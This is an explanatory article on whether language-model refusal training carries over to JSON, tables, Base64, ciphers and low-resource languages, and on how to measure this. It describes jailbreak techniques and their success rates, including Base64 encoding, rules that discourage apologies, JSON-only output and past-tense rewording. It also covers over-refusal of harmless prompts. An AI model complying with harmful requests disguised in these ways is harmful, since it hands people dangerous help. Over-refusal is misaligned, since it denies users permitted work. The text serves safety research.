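# Does refusal training generalize across data formats, encodings and languages?

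## What does refusal training teach, and what counts as a change of format?

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests, such as those for help with a fraud, while still answering harmless ones. Developers mostly train with conversations in ordinary prose, and mostly in English. But people and programs also send models requests as data files, tables, code, ciphers and text in many other languages. A model that declines a request in an English sentence may or may not decline it in those forms. Researchers treat this as a problem of generalization, meaning how far a behaviour learned from one set of examples extends to inputs outside that set.

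### How a model learns to refuse

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first pretrain it to predict an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The pretrained model can continue a recipe or a legal brief, but it doesn't reliably answer questions, let alone decline them. Developers then train it to do both in a second phase called post-training.

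Most developers keep the contents of both phases private. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage and dataset behind a family of open models. The pretraining mix held 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% came from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs and 6.89% from code on GitHub. The team kept only web pages that contain English text and stripped out the layout code. They also kept program files, mathematical papers in their LaTeX source and tables from the PDFs, so the model trained on plenty of text that is not prose.

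Post-training usually starts with instruction tuning, in which developers collect prompts, pair each with a good reply, and train the model to make such replies more probable. Refusal training is easy to include in this step, because the good reply to a harmful prompt is a refusal. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) describes a simple version. Every harmful query gets one of 20 stock refusals, such as "I must decline that request", picked at random, and the set contains two harmless queries for each harmful one. Without the harmless queries, a model could do well in training by refusing everything.

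In many recipes, the next stage trains on preference comparisons. Each comparison contains two answers to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The answers may differ in ways that have little to do with refusal. For many of the pairs in Olmo 3, a large model wrote the preferred answer and a much smaller model wrote the rejected one, so a pair for a harmful prompt may not contrast a refusal with a harmful reply.

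In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, and a scoring system rewards the good ones. Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for chat and tool use, went through this stage on general chat, mathematics and code, with no separate share for safety. OpenAI does reward safety at this stage, and Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe two ways of doing so. The older scheme rewards the model for correctly refusing or complying, a choice that depends on the apparent intent of the prompt. The newer one, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, looks at the answer. Each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

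*r* = *h* × *s*

An answer that clearly breaks the policy scores zero, however useful it is, but a refusal can still score well if it includes an explanation and a safe alternative.

The older scheme can make refusals depend on wording. As an illustration, Yuan and colleagues show two prompts that ask for the same technical details, one neutral in tone and one with a hint of harm. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered the neutral prompt in full and refused the other. The team also trained two otherwise matched models, one under each scheme, and graded their answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The model with the newer training was safer on prompts that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on openly malicious ones.

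Besides refusing harmful requests, models decline questions when they do not know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) notes that standard models learn these two behaviours from different data and at different stages. The difference matters for odd formats because a model may refuse a scrambled request it cannot read without recognising any harm in it.

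### Why the safety data is small and narrow

We know with unusual precision how much of Olmo 3 Instruct's post-training concerns safety. The counts below are numbers of prompts, and the percentages are shares of each training stage.

| Kind of data | Example answers | Preference comparisons |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safety | 110,295 (5.1%) | 26,671 (10.3%) |
| Tool use | 227,579 (10.6%) | none |
| Work with tables | 5,000 (0.2%) | 1,218 (0.5%) |
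| Multilingual chat | 99,987 (4.6%) | 6,523 (2.5%) |
| All data | 2,152,112 | 259,922 |

Even at a generous 1,000 tokens each, Olmo 3's hundred thousand or so safety examples would total about 110 million tokens, roughly one fifty-thousandth of the pretraining mix. Many of them do not concern harm. In CoCoNot, one of Olmo 3's three safety collections, 2,596 of 6,526 prompts raise safety concerns, according to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026). The rest are incomplete, unanswerable or beyond the model's abilities, or they treat the model as a person.

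Developers have reasons to keep the sets small. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that with only 256 safety examples, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2% to 3% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard list of plainly worded harmful requests. More examples could reduce that only slightly, and adding safety data usually increases over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. When the examples were bare refusals, the model answered 48% of a set of harmless but alarming-sounding questions after 256 examples, and 16% after 2,048. Examples that gave a reason instead avoided most of that loss, and the model still answered 71% after 1,024 of them. All these figures come from plain prompts, so a developer who looks only at them will conclude that a few hundred examples are enough, without learning how the model behaves in other formats.

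Collecting more varied data is also hard. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes the obstacles for languages other than English. Native speakers willing to work on such sensitive material are expensive and slow to recruit. Human testers rarely cover small languages at scale, and machine translation does not supply the local context that makes a request harmful in a particular place. Language models often refuse to write the data because it is harmful by design.

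The refusal policy a model learns depends on the examples used to train it (*Refusing Intent, Not Form*, 2026), so narrow data can produce a narrow policy. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes refusals tied to particular words. "Drop", "inject" and "execute" can trigger a refusal, although they are everyday terms in the database language SQL. Adding 248 harmless examples matched to such words gave a better balance of safety and usefulness than adding about 22,000 general harmless examples, so the mix of examples can matter far more than their number. A refusal tied to a word may therefore fail when a change of format hides that word. This is one route to what researchers call mismatched generalization, in which abilities from pretraining extend to inputs that safety training does not cover.

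### What changes when the format changes

Take a mild request that a cautious model might decline. As a sentence, it reads:

> Write me a fake doctor's note so I can skip work on Friday.

The same request can sit in a field of JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data:

```json
{"request": "Write me a fake doctor's note so I can skip work on Friday."}
```

It can also be a row in a table:

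| Document to write | Purpose | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Fake doctor's note | Skip work | Friday |

A person who reads all three understands that someone wants a forged note. The JSON version keeps every word in order and adds a label and some punctuation. The table has no sentence, and its column headings supply part of the meaning. An experiment that compared the sentence with the table would therefore test a change in wording as well as layout. *Multi-Axis Refusal Modulation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) avoids this by matching the words across its prose and structured versions.

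JSON is a serialization format, meaning a convention for writing data as text so that a program can read it back. YAML and TOML, which are common in configuration files, are also serialization formats, as is CSV, the plain-text form of a spreadsheet. Markup puts tags or symbols around text to show its structure or appearance. Web pages use HTML for this, and scientific papers often use LaTeX. XML is both a serialization format and markup, since its tags can hold either data or documents.

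An encoding goes further and rewrites the text in other symbols, using a rule that anyone who knows it can reverse. Examples include Base64, which represents data with 64 characters, and ciphers that swap each letter for another. After encoding, the words "fake doctor's note" no longer appear in the request, and a model has to recover them before it can evaluate them.

Translation also replaces the words, but with the ordinary words of another language. The hard cases are low-resource languages, which have little text in the training data; some studies put the cut-off at 0.1% of web text. Form and meaning are harder to separate here. Neuwinger and colleagues distinguish direct translations of test prompts from localized versions, which also swap in a group, event or institution from the local culture. Only direct translation is purely a change of form, because localization also changes what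 the prompt is about. A model may fail on a localized prompt because it doesn't recognize the local reference.

The format gap for any of these forms is the model's refusal rate on harmful requests in plain English prose minus its refusal rate on the same requests in that form. A positive gap means the model refuses less often in that form.

### Three situations that are easy to confuse

In the examples so far, the request itself takes an unusual form. The user still wants the forged note, so if a model should refuse the request as a sentence, it should also refuse it as a JSON field. The question of whether refusals carry over to configuration files, tables, markup, ciphers and low-resource languages is mainly about requests like these.

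Suppose an office worker uploads a folder of letters, including a forged doctor's note, and asks for a translation. This is a harmless request involving harmful material. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in this situation by combining 1,357 harmful texts with nine ordinary tasks, such as translating, summarizing and polishing. Translation produced harmful output for 51% of the texts on average. The models differed widely. For each text, Llama 3 produced harmful output in an average of 0.18 of the nine tasks, and Qwen3 in 3.9.

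It is debatable whether those outputs count as failures. Chu and colleagues think a model should refuse, and they cite a professional code that requires translators to turn down material that could harm the public. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) treats translating a dangerous question into French as a legitimate task and counts a refusal as an error, although it holds that a model should refuse to make a call to violence more persuasive. Much of the disagreement comes from the material being translated. Chu and colleagues supplied harmful answers of about 311 tokens each, so a translation passes on the harmful content, whereas a translated question contains no instructions to follow. A refusal rate for document processing is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the documents contained harmful questions or harmful answers.

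A file can also contain commands addressed to the model, such as an instruction to ignore its user. These commands are a security problem with its own remedies. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes sample rules requiring a model to treat supplied text as content to process, never as commands. A model could follow this requirement and still translate a harmful manual. One version of the rules adds a fallback for text that is itself dangerous, which is to keep the result general or decline the unsafe part.

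The last situation restricts the form of the answer. An office program might send the model a request for the forged note and accept only a completed form, with fields for a doctor's name, a diagnosis and a date. The request may be in plain English, but the form has no field for declining. *When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related restriction on 14 models, using multiple-choice questions. Models that refused in open conversation often gave harmful answers when none of the choices let them decline. Adding an explicit option to refuse sharply reduced the rate of harmful answers for several of the more capable models, often to near zero. This suggests that some of these models could recognize the harm but had no permitted way to refuse.

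Tool calls count as a change of format. A tool call is a structured message that a model generates to make a program do something, such as send an email, so the answer is an action and a refusal has to replace or interrupt it. Code can change the format of either the request or the answer. A user may write the request as code, or ask in plain English for a harmful program.

### Structured text in everyday use

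These forms are all ordinary. Chen and colleagues list form filling, content moderation, surveys and tool use among the tasks that require output in a fixed format. In Olmo 3, a single use of a tool involves several layers of structure. The developer describes the available tools in OpenAPI, a standard usually written in JSON or YAML. The model replies with a function call in Python code between XML tags, and the result comes back in a separate channel. Olmo 3's simulated tool-use data includes refusals, but the ones Ettinger and colleagues describe are for missing information or missing tools.

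Safety tests have mostly measured free-text answers. Of the seven earlier safety benchmarks compared in *SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024), five tested only free-text answers, one tested only multiple-choice questions, and one covered both. In the paper's own tests of 13 models, most did worse at picking out or judging harmful answers than at replying safely to direct requests. Two years later, Chen and colleagues still describe safety training and evaluation as centred on open-ended answers. If a company tests a model with chat prompts and then connects it to software that sends JSON, it is relying on refusals it hasn't tested on that kind of input.

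## How can a failure to refuse be told apart from a failure to understand?

Suppose a tester sends a model the same 100 harmful prompts twice, first in plain English and then in another form, such as a cipher or a different language. In English the model refuses 90 and answers 10. In the other form it refuses 40, answers 30, and responds to the remaining 30 with garbled or off-topic text because it can't read them. A tester who counts every non-refusal as an answer would wrongly conclude that the model helped with 60. The tester therefore needs three labels: refused, answered and not understood.

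The refusal rate now depends on which prompts the tester counts:

- Over all prompts: 40 / 100 = 40%
- Over the prompts the model understood: 40 / (40 + 30) = 57%

The format gap is 50 percentage points by the first calculation and 33 by the second. Users will see the first gap, but the second is a better measure of whether refusal training carried over because it leaves out prompts the model could not assess. It is still imperfect, since the 70 prompts the model understood may be simpler than the rest, so the tester should recompute the English rate on the same 70. No one can know how the model would have treated the other 30 if it had understood them, and its overall refusal rate could have been anywhere from 40% to 70%.

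With only two labels, testers can draw opposite conclusions from the same 100 answers. A tester who counts every non-refusal as a failure reports 60% failures, while one who counts every harmless output as safe reports 70% safety. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) shows the problem with the second way of counting. In an audit of 200 Chinese and Hindi answers that an automatic judge had labelled non-harmful, only 40% were genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model either declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer.

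*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares responses in English and seven African languages, labelling each as a refusal, a harmful answer or a "deflection", which neither refuses nor helps. GPT-3.5 refused 56.3% of harmful prompts in English and 17.8% in the African languages, but its rate of harmful answers barely changed, from 39.9% to 38.1%, because most of the lost refusals became deflections. With deflections excluded, its refusal rate still fell from about 59% to 32%, so refusal did weaken on the prompts it engaged with. Deflection is not always a sign of confusion, since Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the prompts in English, which it reads well. *Multi-Axis Refusal Modulation in Frontier Language Models* also reports that when refusals fell, some model families complied and others evaded the request.

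### Harmless prompts as a control

A model may refuse an odd-looking prompt because it looks odd. To detect this, testers also send harmless prompts in the same form and calculate refusal selectivity:

selectivity = refusal rate on harmful prompts − refusal rate on harmless prompts

If the model in the example also refuses 15 of 100 harmless prompts in the new form, its selectivity there is 40 − 15 = 25 points. A model that refuses everything scores zero, and so does one that refuses nothing. Selectivity therefore corrects for general caution, which would raise the refusal rate on harmful prompts. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) use the measure in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, a study of 23 languages. Both refusal rates still need to be reported, because a model that refuses 90% of harmful prompts and 50% of harmless ones has the same selectivity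 as a model that refuses 40% of harmful prompts and no harmless ones.

The harmless prompts should resemble the harmful ones as closely as possible. Akinode and colleagues use pairs such as a guide to cheating in online exams and a guide to getting an edge in them. They also treat refusals of the harmless prompts as a possible sign that the model has not understood them.

*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) shows how much a control set of harmless prompts can change the interpretation of refusal results. Dahir sent 100 harmful prompts to four small open models in English and Somali. In English, the models refused 83% to 100% of the prompts, and none of their answers were unclear. The table shows the Somali results and the refusals of 50 harmless Somali prompts. Its last column is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones.

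| Model | Refused | Answered | Unclear | Refusal rate without unclear outputs | Harmless prompts refused | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-9B | 60 | 10 | 30 | 86% | 4% | 56 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25 | 4 | 71 | 86% | 12% | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 12 | 81 | 37% | 0% | 7 |
| Aya-23-8B | 5 | 4 | 91 | 56% | 34% | −29 |

Qwen gave no on-topic answers to the harmless Somali prompts, so its 25 refusals are weak evidence that it recognized any harm, even though it looks as safe as Gemma when unclear outputs are excluded. Aya refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. Only Gemma, which stayed on topic for 62% of the harmless prompts, understood enough Somali for its gap to be good evidence about refusal. Dahir added the harmless prompts after the main experiment and did not match them to the harmful ones, so the selectivity figures are rough.

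### Following each request from one form to another

Overall rates can hide which requests changed. A model might answer 30 prompts in the new form, including several that it would have answered in English anyway. Conditioned divergence removes those:

conditioned divergence = requests refused in chat and carried out in the other form / requests refused in chat

In the example, suppose that 22 of the 30 answered prompts are among the 90 that the model refused in English. The conditioned divergence is 22 / 90, or 24%. The other eight do not count because the model had not refused them in English. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses the measure to compare chat with tool calls, and reports divergences of 10% to 52% across five models under ordinary prompting. The calculation includes only the prompts that each model refused in chat, so a model does not get a higher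 score just because it seldom refuses there.

The measure corrects for the starting refusal rate but not for comprehension. If the model could not understand 28 of the 90 prompts in the new form, they still count as requests it did not carry out, which makes it look safer. Over the 62 it understood, the divergence is 22 / 62, or 35%. Divergence can also arise by chance, because a model whose answers vary from run to run would carry out some requests on a second attempt in chat that it refused on the first. Repeating the chat test shows how much divergence occurs without any change of form.

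This comparison is based on the idea that safety should depend on what a request means. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a test, using pairs of inputs that have the same meaning and the same harmfulness, such as a request in English and its translation. A system passes for a given type of pair if a safe response to one input guarantees a safe response to the other. If refusal is the safe response, conditioned divergence estimates how often this guarantee fails in one direction, where the system refuses a request in chat but not in the other form.

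A guarantee over every possible pair is very demanding, so Broomfield and colleagues also propose a narrower target, limited to changes of form that people can explain and that cause failures across several models and many harmful goals. Even the full test measures only consistency. A system that answers every harmful request in both forms passes, because it never gives the safe response that would trigger the guarantee. The refusal rate in plain English is needed to show whether the system refuses harmful requests in the first place. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) therefore recommends reporting consistency across equivalent versions alongside the usual benchmark score.

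### Checking that only the form has changed

These comparisons fail if the user asks for different things in the two versions. The safest control is to keep the wording identical, as in the JSON version of the doctor's note request, but a new setting sometimes leads to new wording. In the benchmark by Gupta and colleagues, the versions with tools name specific tools and the chat versions do not, so the measured divergence includes the effect of that difference.

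When a test requires changing a prompt's words, testers can check whether the meaning survived. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, translated parts of harmful prompts into Chinese or Spanish and had a language model check each result. After all their checks, 190 of 300 prompts remained. The checks eliminated every copyright prompt and all but three of 20 chemical and biological ones, so the results cover a narrower set of harms. The model also marked 24 unaltered English copyright prompts as having lost their original intent.

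Zhou and colleagues also found that cutting answers short can distort a comparison. A limit of 1,024 tokens truncated 10% of one model's answers, and the share truncated differed by 6.8 percentage points between versions of the prompts. A judge may read a truncated answer as a refusal or as a failure to help. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, fewer than 1% of answers were truncated.

Comprehension has to be tested separately from refusal. For an encoding, the tester can ask the model to decode some text and compare the result with the original. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) did this with five models in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* On harmless text in a simple letter-substitution cipher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 99% of the samples exactly, GPT-4o 90% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 4%. A low rate of harmful answers from Gemini in this cipher would therefore be weak evidence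 about its safety training.

Decoding tests should use harmless text. Claude's score dropped to 64% on harmful instructions in the same cipher, probably in part because it declined to decode some of them. Requiring an exact match is also strict, since a model can get a letter wrong and still follow the request. And a model that can decode text when that is its only task may not do so reliably when it also has to produce an answer.

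### Answers that comply but are useless

Some answers follow the request and still give no real help. One early study reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time against GPT-4. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce this and found that the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their scoring method, StrongREJECT, rates the quality of an answer as well as the model's willingness to give one:

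score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A language model rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and the method rescales both ratings to between 0 and 1. An answer rated 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.25 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.38. Souly and colleagues compared several scoring methods with human ratings of 1,361 answers. Searching for standard refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale, while StrongREJECT was off by 0.01 on average.

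Disguising a request can make the model worse at the task. Souly and colleagues tested 37 ways of rewriting prompts. The ones that most reduced refusals also tended to lower the quality of answers from a model without safety training and GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions, and a model's reluctance to help can't explain either result.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss using questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions, got around the refusals, and checked whether the answers were correct:

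jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after bypassing refusal) / original accuracy

If a model's accuracy is 90% originally and 45% after its refusal is bypassed, the tax is 50%. The second accuracy covers only questions the model answered, so refusals do not lower it. Some methods barely reduced accuracy, while others that heavily rewrote the request cut it by up to 92%. Bypassing a refusal therefore does not always make the answer worse, and testers have to measure the effect for each form of request.

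Nikolić and colleagues included a control that separates the effect of alarming content from that of unfamiliar wording. They reworded school mathematics problems to involve things like bombs, then made a second version with unicorns and other odd but harmless things. They kept a bomb problem only if the model could solve its unicorn version. A tester could similarly put ordinary mathematics problems into JSON or Swahili to measure how much accuracy the model loses from the change of format or language alone.

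A quality score cannot replace the three labels. StrongREJECT gives both firm refusals and gibberish a score of zero. Broomfield and colleagues use it in their equivalence tests, where a zero means that the model either refused or failed to decode the prompt. They also count any score above zero as a successful attack, so a slightly useful answer counts as much as a detailed one.

### Errors in the judge

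Most studies collect too many answers for people to read, so they use another language model as a judge to label them. If the judge makes more errors in one format or language than in another, the measured refusal rates can differ even when the true rates are the same. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful prompts in each of two languages, and the judge misses 5% of the refusals in one and 25% in the other. The measured rates will be 76% and 60%, a 16-point gap caused entirely by the judge's errors.

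Even in English, judges differ a good deal in accuracy. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six of them with human labels. On 330 answers without outright refusals, more than a third of the attacks that the JailbreakBench judge marked as successful had failed according to the human labels. The best method, JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores each part, wrongly marked only 3.9% of failed attacks as successful. People disagree too. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, pairs of annotators agreed on 89.7% to 95.3% of answers, and most of the disputed answers gave partial help. Refusals are usually easier to label than harmful answers. In an audit of 185 responses by Zhou and colleagues, both judges matched people better on refusal than on unsafe compliance.

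Automatic judges make further errors in other languages. Akinode and colleagues had native speakers label 1,500 answers and found that the judge agreed with them less in lower-resource languages. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), two automatic judges agreed closely in every language, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But when a native Telugu speaker reviewed the main judge's labels, the kappa was only 0.56, and four prompts accounted for most of the disagreements. Checking one model against another can therefore miss an error they share. Many studies would not detect such an error. Of 33 papers surveyed in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), eight did not check the judge at all, and some others checked it only in English.

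The models used as judges also have safety training, so they can refuse to label an answer. The Claude model that Dahir used declined to label 34 of 800 answers, which Dahir then labeled by hand. Mu avoided this problem by using a model with its refusals removed.

Measuring selectivity gives some protection against a judge that mislabels non-refusals as refusals, a bias Aziz and colleagues found in their judge. If the judge mislabels the same fraction *f* of non-refusals among harmful and harmless prompts, the measured selectivity is the true value multiplied by (1 − *f*), so the error shrinks selectivity without reversing its sign. But *f* may be larger in a language the judge handles poorly, and selectivity will then appear lower in that language than in English even if the model behaves the same in both.

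## Why might refusals fail to carry over to new formats?

Suppose that after all these checks, a model still refuses a request in English but answers the same request in Base64, which it understands. The best-known explanation comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which studied why safety training failed on the leading chatbots of the time and proposed two causes. Under mismatched generalization, safety training does not carry over to the unfamiliar input. Under competing objectives, it does carry over, but something else the model learned in training outweighs it.

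### Mismatched generalization

The argument has four steps:

1. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does.
2. From that text, the model learns to read forms that appear in none of its safety examples, such as Base64.
3. Its habit of following instructions extends to those forms.
4. Its habit of refusing does not, so it treats a harmful request in such a form like any other request.

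The first step is almost certainly right, because so little of Olmo 3's training data concerns safety. The difference between steps 3 and 4 is less certain. Wei and colleagues largely assume that instruction-following generalizes further than refusal, but developers teach both in post-training, mostly with ordinary prose, so the difference needs an explanation. One plausible reason is that safety data is a small part of post-training too, at least in Olmo 3, so the model learns to answer as a rule and refuse as an exception. It would then probably answer wherever it doesn't recognize the exception.

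### Competing objectives

Developers train a single model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. Wei and colleagues argue that a prompt can make these aims conflict. A user might ask for the forged doctor's note and add rules about wording that a normal refusal would break, so the model may comply even if it can identify the request as harmful. Once it has started to comply, its pretraining also makes it more likely to continue than to change course abruptly.

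In one study, GPT-4 answered 3% of harmful prompts as written and 25% when the prompts came with rules that discouraged apologies. When the researchers reversed the rules to invite an apology, it answered none. All three versions were in ordinary English, so an unfamiliar form can't explain the difference.

### The Base64 experiment

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful prompts in April and May 2023. Half the prompts came from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, and the researchers adapted the rest from Anthropic's records of red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. Developers had already used such examples in safety training, which should have made the prompts easier for the models to refuse. The researchers labelled each output by hand as a refusal, a harmful answer or unclear. Developers have since replaced all three models.

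The table compares plain English with a version in which the request was in Base64 and the model had to reply in Base64 too.

| Model | Refused in English | Answered in English | Refused in Base64 | Answered in Base64 | Unclear in Base64 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 3% | 6% | 3% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 3% | 66% | 34% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3 | 100% | 0% | 56% | 38% | 6% |

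GPT-3.5 Turbo, the smaller of the two OpenAI models, mostly failed to understand the Base64 prompts, and it also failed a harmless question in Base64. GPT-4 got the harmless question right and answered 11 of the 32 harmful prompts. This is why Wei and colleagues think that as models become more capable, a gap can open between what they understand and what they refuse. A model that can't read Base64 can't usefully answer harmful prompts written in it. A more capable model can, and unless it also learns to refuse them, some prompts that used to produce nonsense will produce harmful answers. This can happen even if the newer model is safer in ordinary use. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

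Because the raw format gap includes the unclear outputs, it would suggest the opposite, at 91 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo (97 − 6) and 28 points for GPT-4 (94 − 66).

Two models are weak evidence for a trend, especially since they differ in training as well as size. The comprehension check was also only one question. Claude v1.3 failed it in Base64 but gave on-topic harmful answers to 12 of the 32 Base64 prompts, so it could evidently read the encoding to some extent.

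Further tests complicate the explanation. With only the request in Base64, GPT-4 answered 9% of the prompts and Claude none. With only the answer in Base64, GPT-4 answered 6% and Claude 3%. The high rates appeared when both were in Base64. Wei and colleagues concluded that encoding the request matters more than encoding the answer, but GPT-4 answered just one more prompt when only the request was encoded than when only the answer was, and Claude answered one fewer. Much of the effect in the main example of mismatched generalization therefore comes from the form of the answer.

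The results suggest that a model's decision to refuse depends partly on the words it has already written, which is close to the competing-objectives explanation in "Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" But a model may also fail to refuse in Base64 because it was never trained to write refusals that way, which would be mismatched generalization. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

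### What the hypothesis predicts

If mismatched generalization is the right explanation, a model should give harmful answers more often in formats that it can read but that its safety training left out. This increase should shrink once safety training covers those formats, and it should not appear in formats the model cannot read.

Good evidence shows that models read some forms of text much better than others. Maskey and colleagues scored models from 0 to 1 on how well they decoded text, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.98 on Morse code but 0.07 on Bacon's cipher, which is simple but rare. They conclude that models decode only the methods that occur in pretraining text. They inferred this from how common each method is, since developers do not publish their pretraining data. Bacon's cipher also makes a text nearly eight times as long in tokens, which could cause failures by itself.

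However, *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that models partly understand some ciphers they cannot fully decode. GPT-4 showed this partial understanding in the 2023 results for ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with another. It refused seven of the 32 prompts, answered five, and gave unclear output for the other 20. Testers should therefore expect harmful answers to increase gradually as comprehension improves.

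The prediction about readable forms is harder to test because outsiders rarely know what the safety training contained. Wei and colleagues also tried leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking digits and symbols. Claude v1.3 got the harmless question right in leetspeak and refused all 32 harmful prompts, as it did in English. Anthropic may have trained it on leetspeak, or refusals may have carried over without such training. The hypothesis explains nothing if a researcher can account for every refusal by assuming that training covered the form and every failure by assuming that it did not. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their ideas only indirectly with closed models. Later studies have run the proper test by training a model on known safety data, adding examples in one new form and measuring the change.

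### Other explanations

The rival accounts differ in where they expect failures and in what they expect to help.

| Explanation | Where failures should appear | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched generalization | Forms the model reads well but safety training left out | Safety examples in those forms |
| Competing objectives | Prompts whose instructions make refusing difficult, even in plain English | A permitted way to refuse, or training that gives safety priority |
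| Weak comprehension | Forms in which the model also does badly on harmless tasks | Better reading ability |
| Surface cues | Prompts without the wording of the safety examples, even in plain English | More varied examples, or training to reason about harm |

A model that understands a format poorly may still comply with a harmful request, rather than produce gibberish, because it misses what makes the request harmful. For example, it might work out that a scrambled request asks for a letter but miss the part that makes the letter a forgery. If this explains the failures, greater ability should help refusals carry over to new formats, whereas under mismatched generalization greater ability can create new failures.

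The surface-cue account is that models learn to refuse certain words and phrasings more than the harm behind them. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to give short refusals, using either 800 or 5,000 harmful requests mixed with a larger number of harmless ones. Even the smaller set was enough to teach the model to refuse plainly worded harmful requests. The models did much worse on four kinds of rewritten request, one of which put the request in the past tense. The past tense is common and easy to read, so this failure suggests that refusal can depend on shallow features of a prompt.

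Wang and colleagues also looked at the models' internal activations. Plain harmful requests were clearly separate from harmless ones, but the rewritten harmful requests overlapped with the harmless ones. They relate this to a standard result about learning in one setting and testing in another, which they state informally:

error on new inputs ≤ error on training inputs + distance between the two kinds of input + λ

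The distance depends on how the model represents the inputs, and λ is error that remains whatever the model learns. Better performance on plain requests reduces only the first term. If the model represents a JSON or Base64 request very differently from the requests it trained on, the limit on its error stays high. A high limit allows failure but does not guarantee it, so the formula helps organize the problem but is not evidence that refusals will fail.

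The same team argues that the models had the knowledge they needed. When they sampled 128 answers to each prompt and judged the model by the best one, the attack success rate on rewritten requests fell by 60% on average. That is a lenient test. A model that refuses a prompt only 2% of the time has a 92% chance of refusing at least once in 128 attempts:

1 − 0.98¹²⁸ ≈ 0.92

The automatic judge also checked for unsafe content, so it could count a confused but harmless answer as a success. The result still shows that the model could usually refuse, which is evidence against a complete failure to learn. It is weaker evidence that the model understood why it should refuse.

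Reliance on surface cues can be one cause of mismatched generalization, but the two explanations make different predictions when a format preserves the wording, as JSON does with the doctor's note request. If refusals depend on those words, the model should refuse the JSON version nearly as often as the original, even if JSON is rare in the safety data. A model that relies on these words should also refuse some harmless requests that contain them.

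Safe behaviour may be inherently harder to generalize to new tasks than behaviour that ignores safety. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) compared learners that imitated a safe teacher with learners that imitated a teacher who ignored safety, in a mathematical control problem, in simulated drone flight and with a language model working in customer-management software. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe teacher was considerably harder to imitate on new ones. For the control problem, the paper proves that, in many cases, a slight change in the task can change the best safe behaviour more sharply than the best unsafe behaviour, which makes the safe behaviour harder to infer from examples.

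This reasoning probably does not apply to formats. In those experiments the safe action varied with the task, while a request for a forged note calls for the same refusal in prose, JSON or Base64. Safety training can also carry over to cases that differ in form from its examples. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes agents trained to stay within the limits of their authorization. The training reduced violations even when the researchers reworded the limits, or kept a task's rules but changed its documents and tools, although these agents were learning to respect permissions rather than to refuse harmful requests.

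### Why JSON can involve several causes

Wei and colleagues give requests for JSON output as an example of mismatched generalization, because safety training may not have included answers in that format. But in their experiments they group JSON with style restrictions, which they associate with competing objectives. The model had to answer only in JSON and keep each entry to a fixed number of words. GPT-4 answered 34% of the harmful prompts under this restriction, GPT-3.5 Turbo 28% and Claude v1.3 9%.

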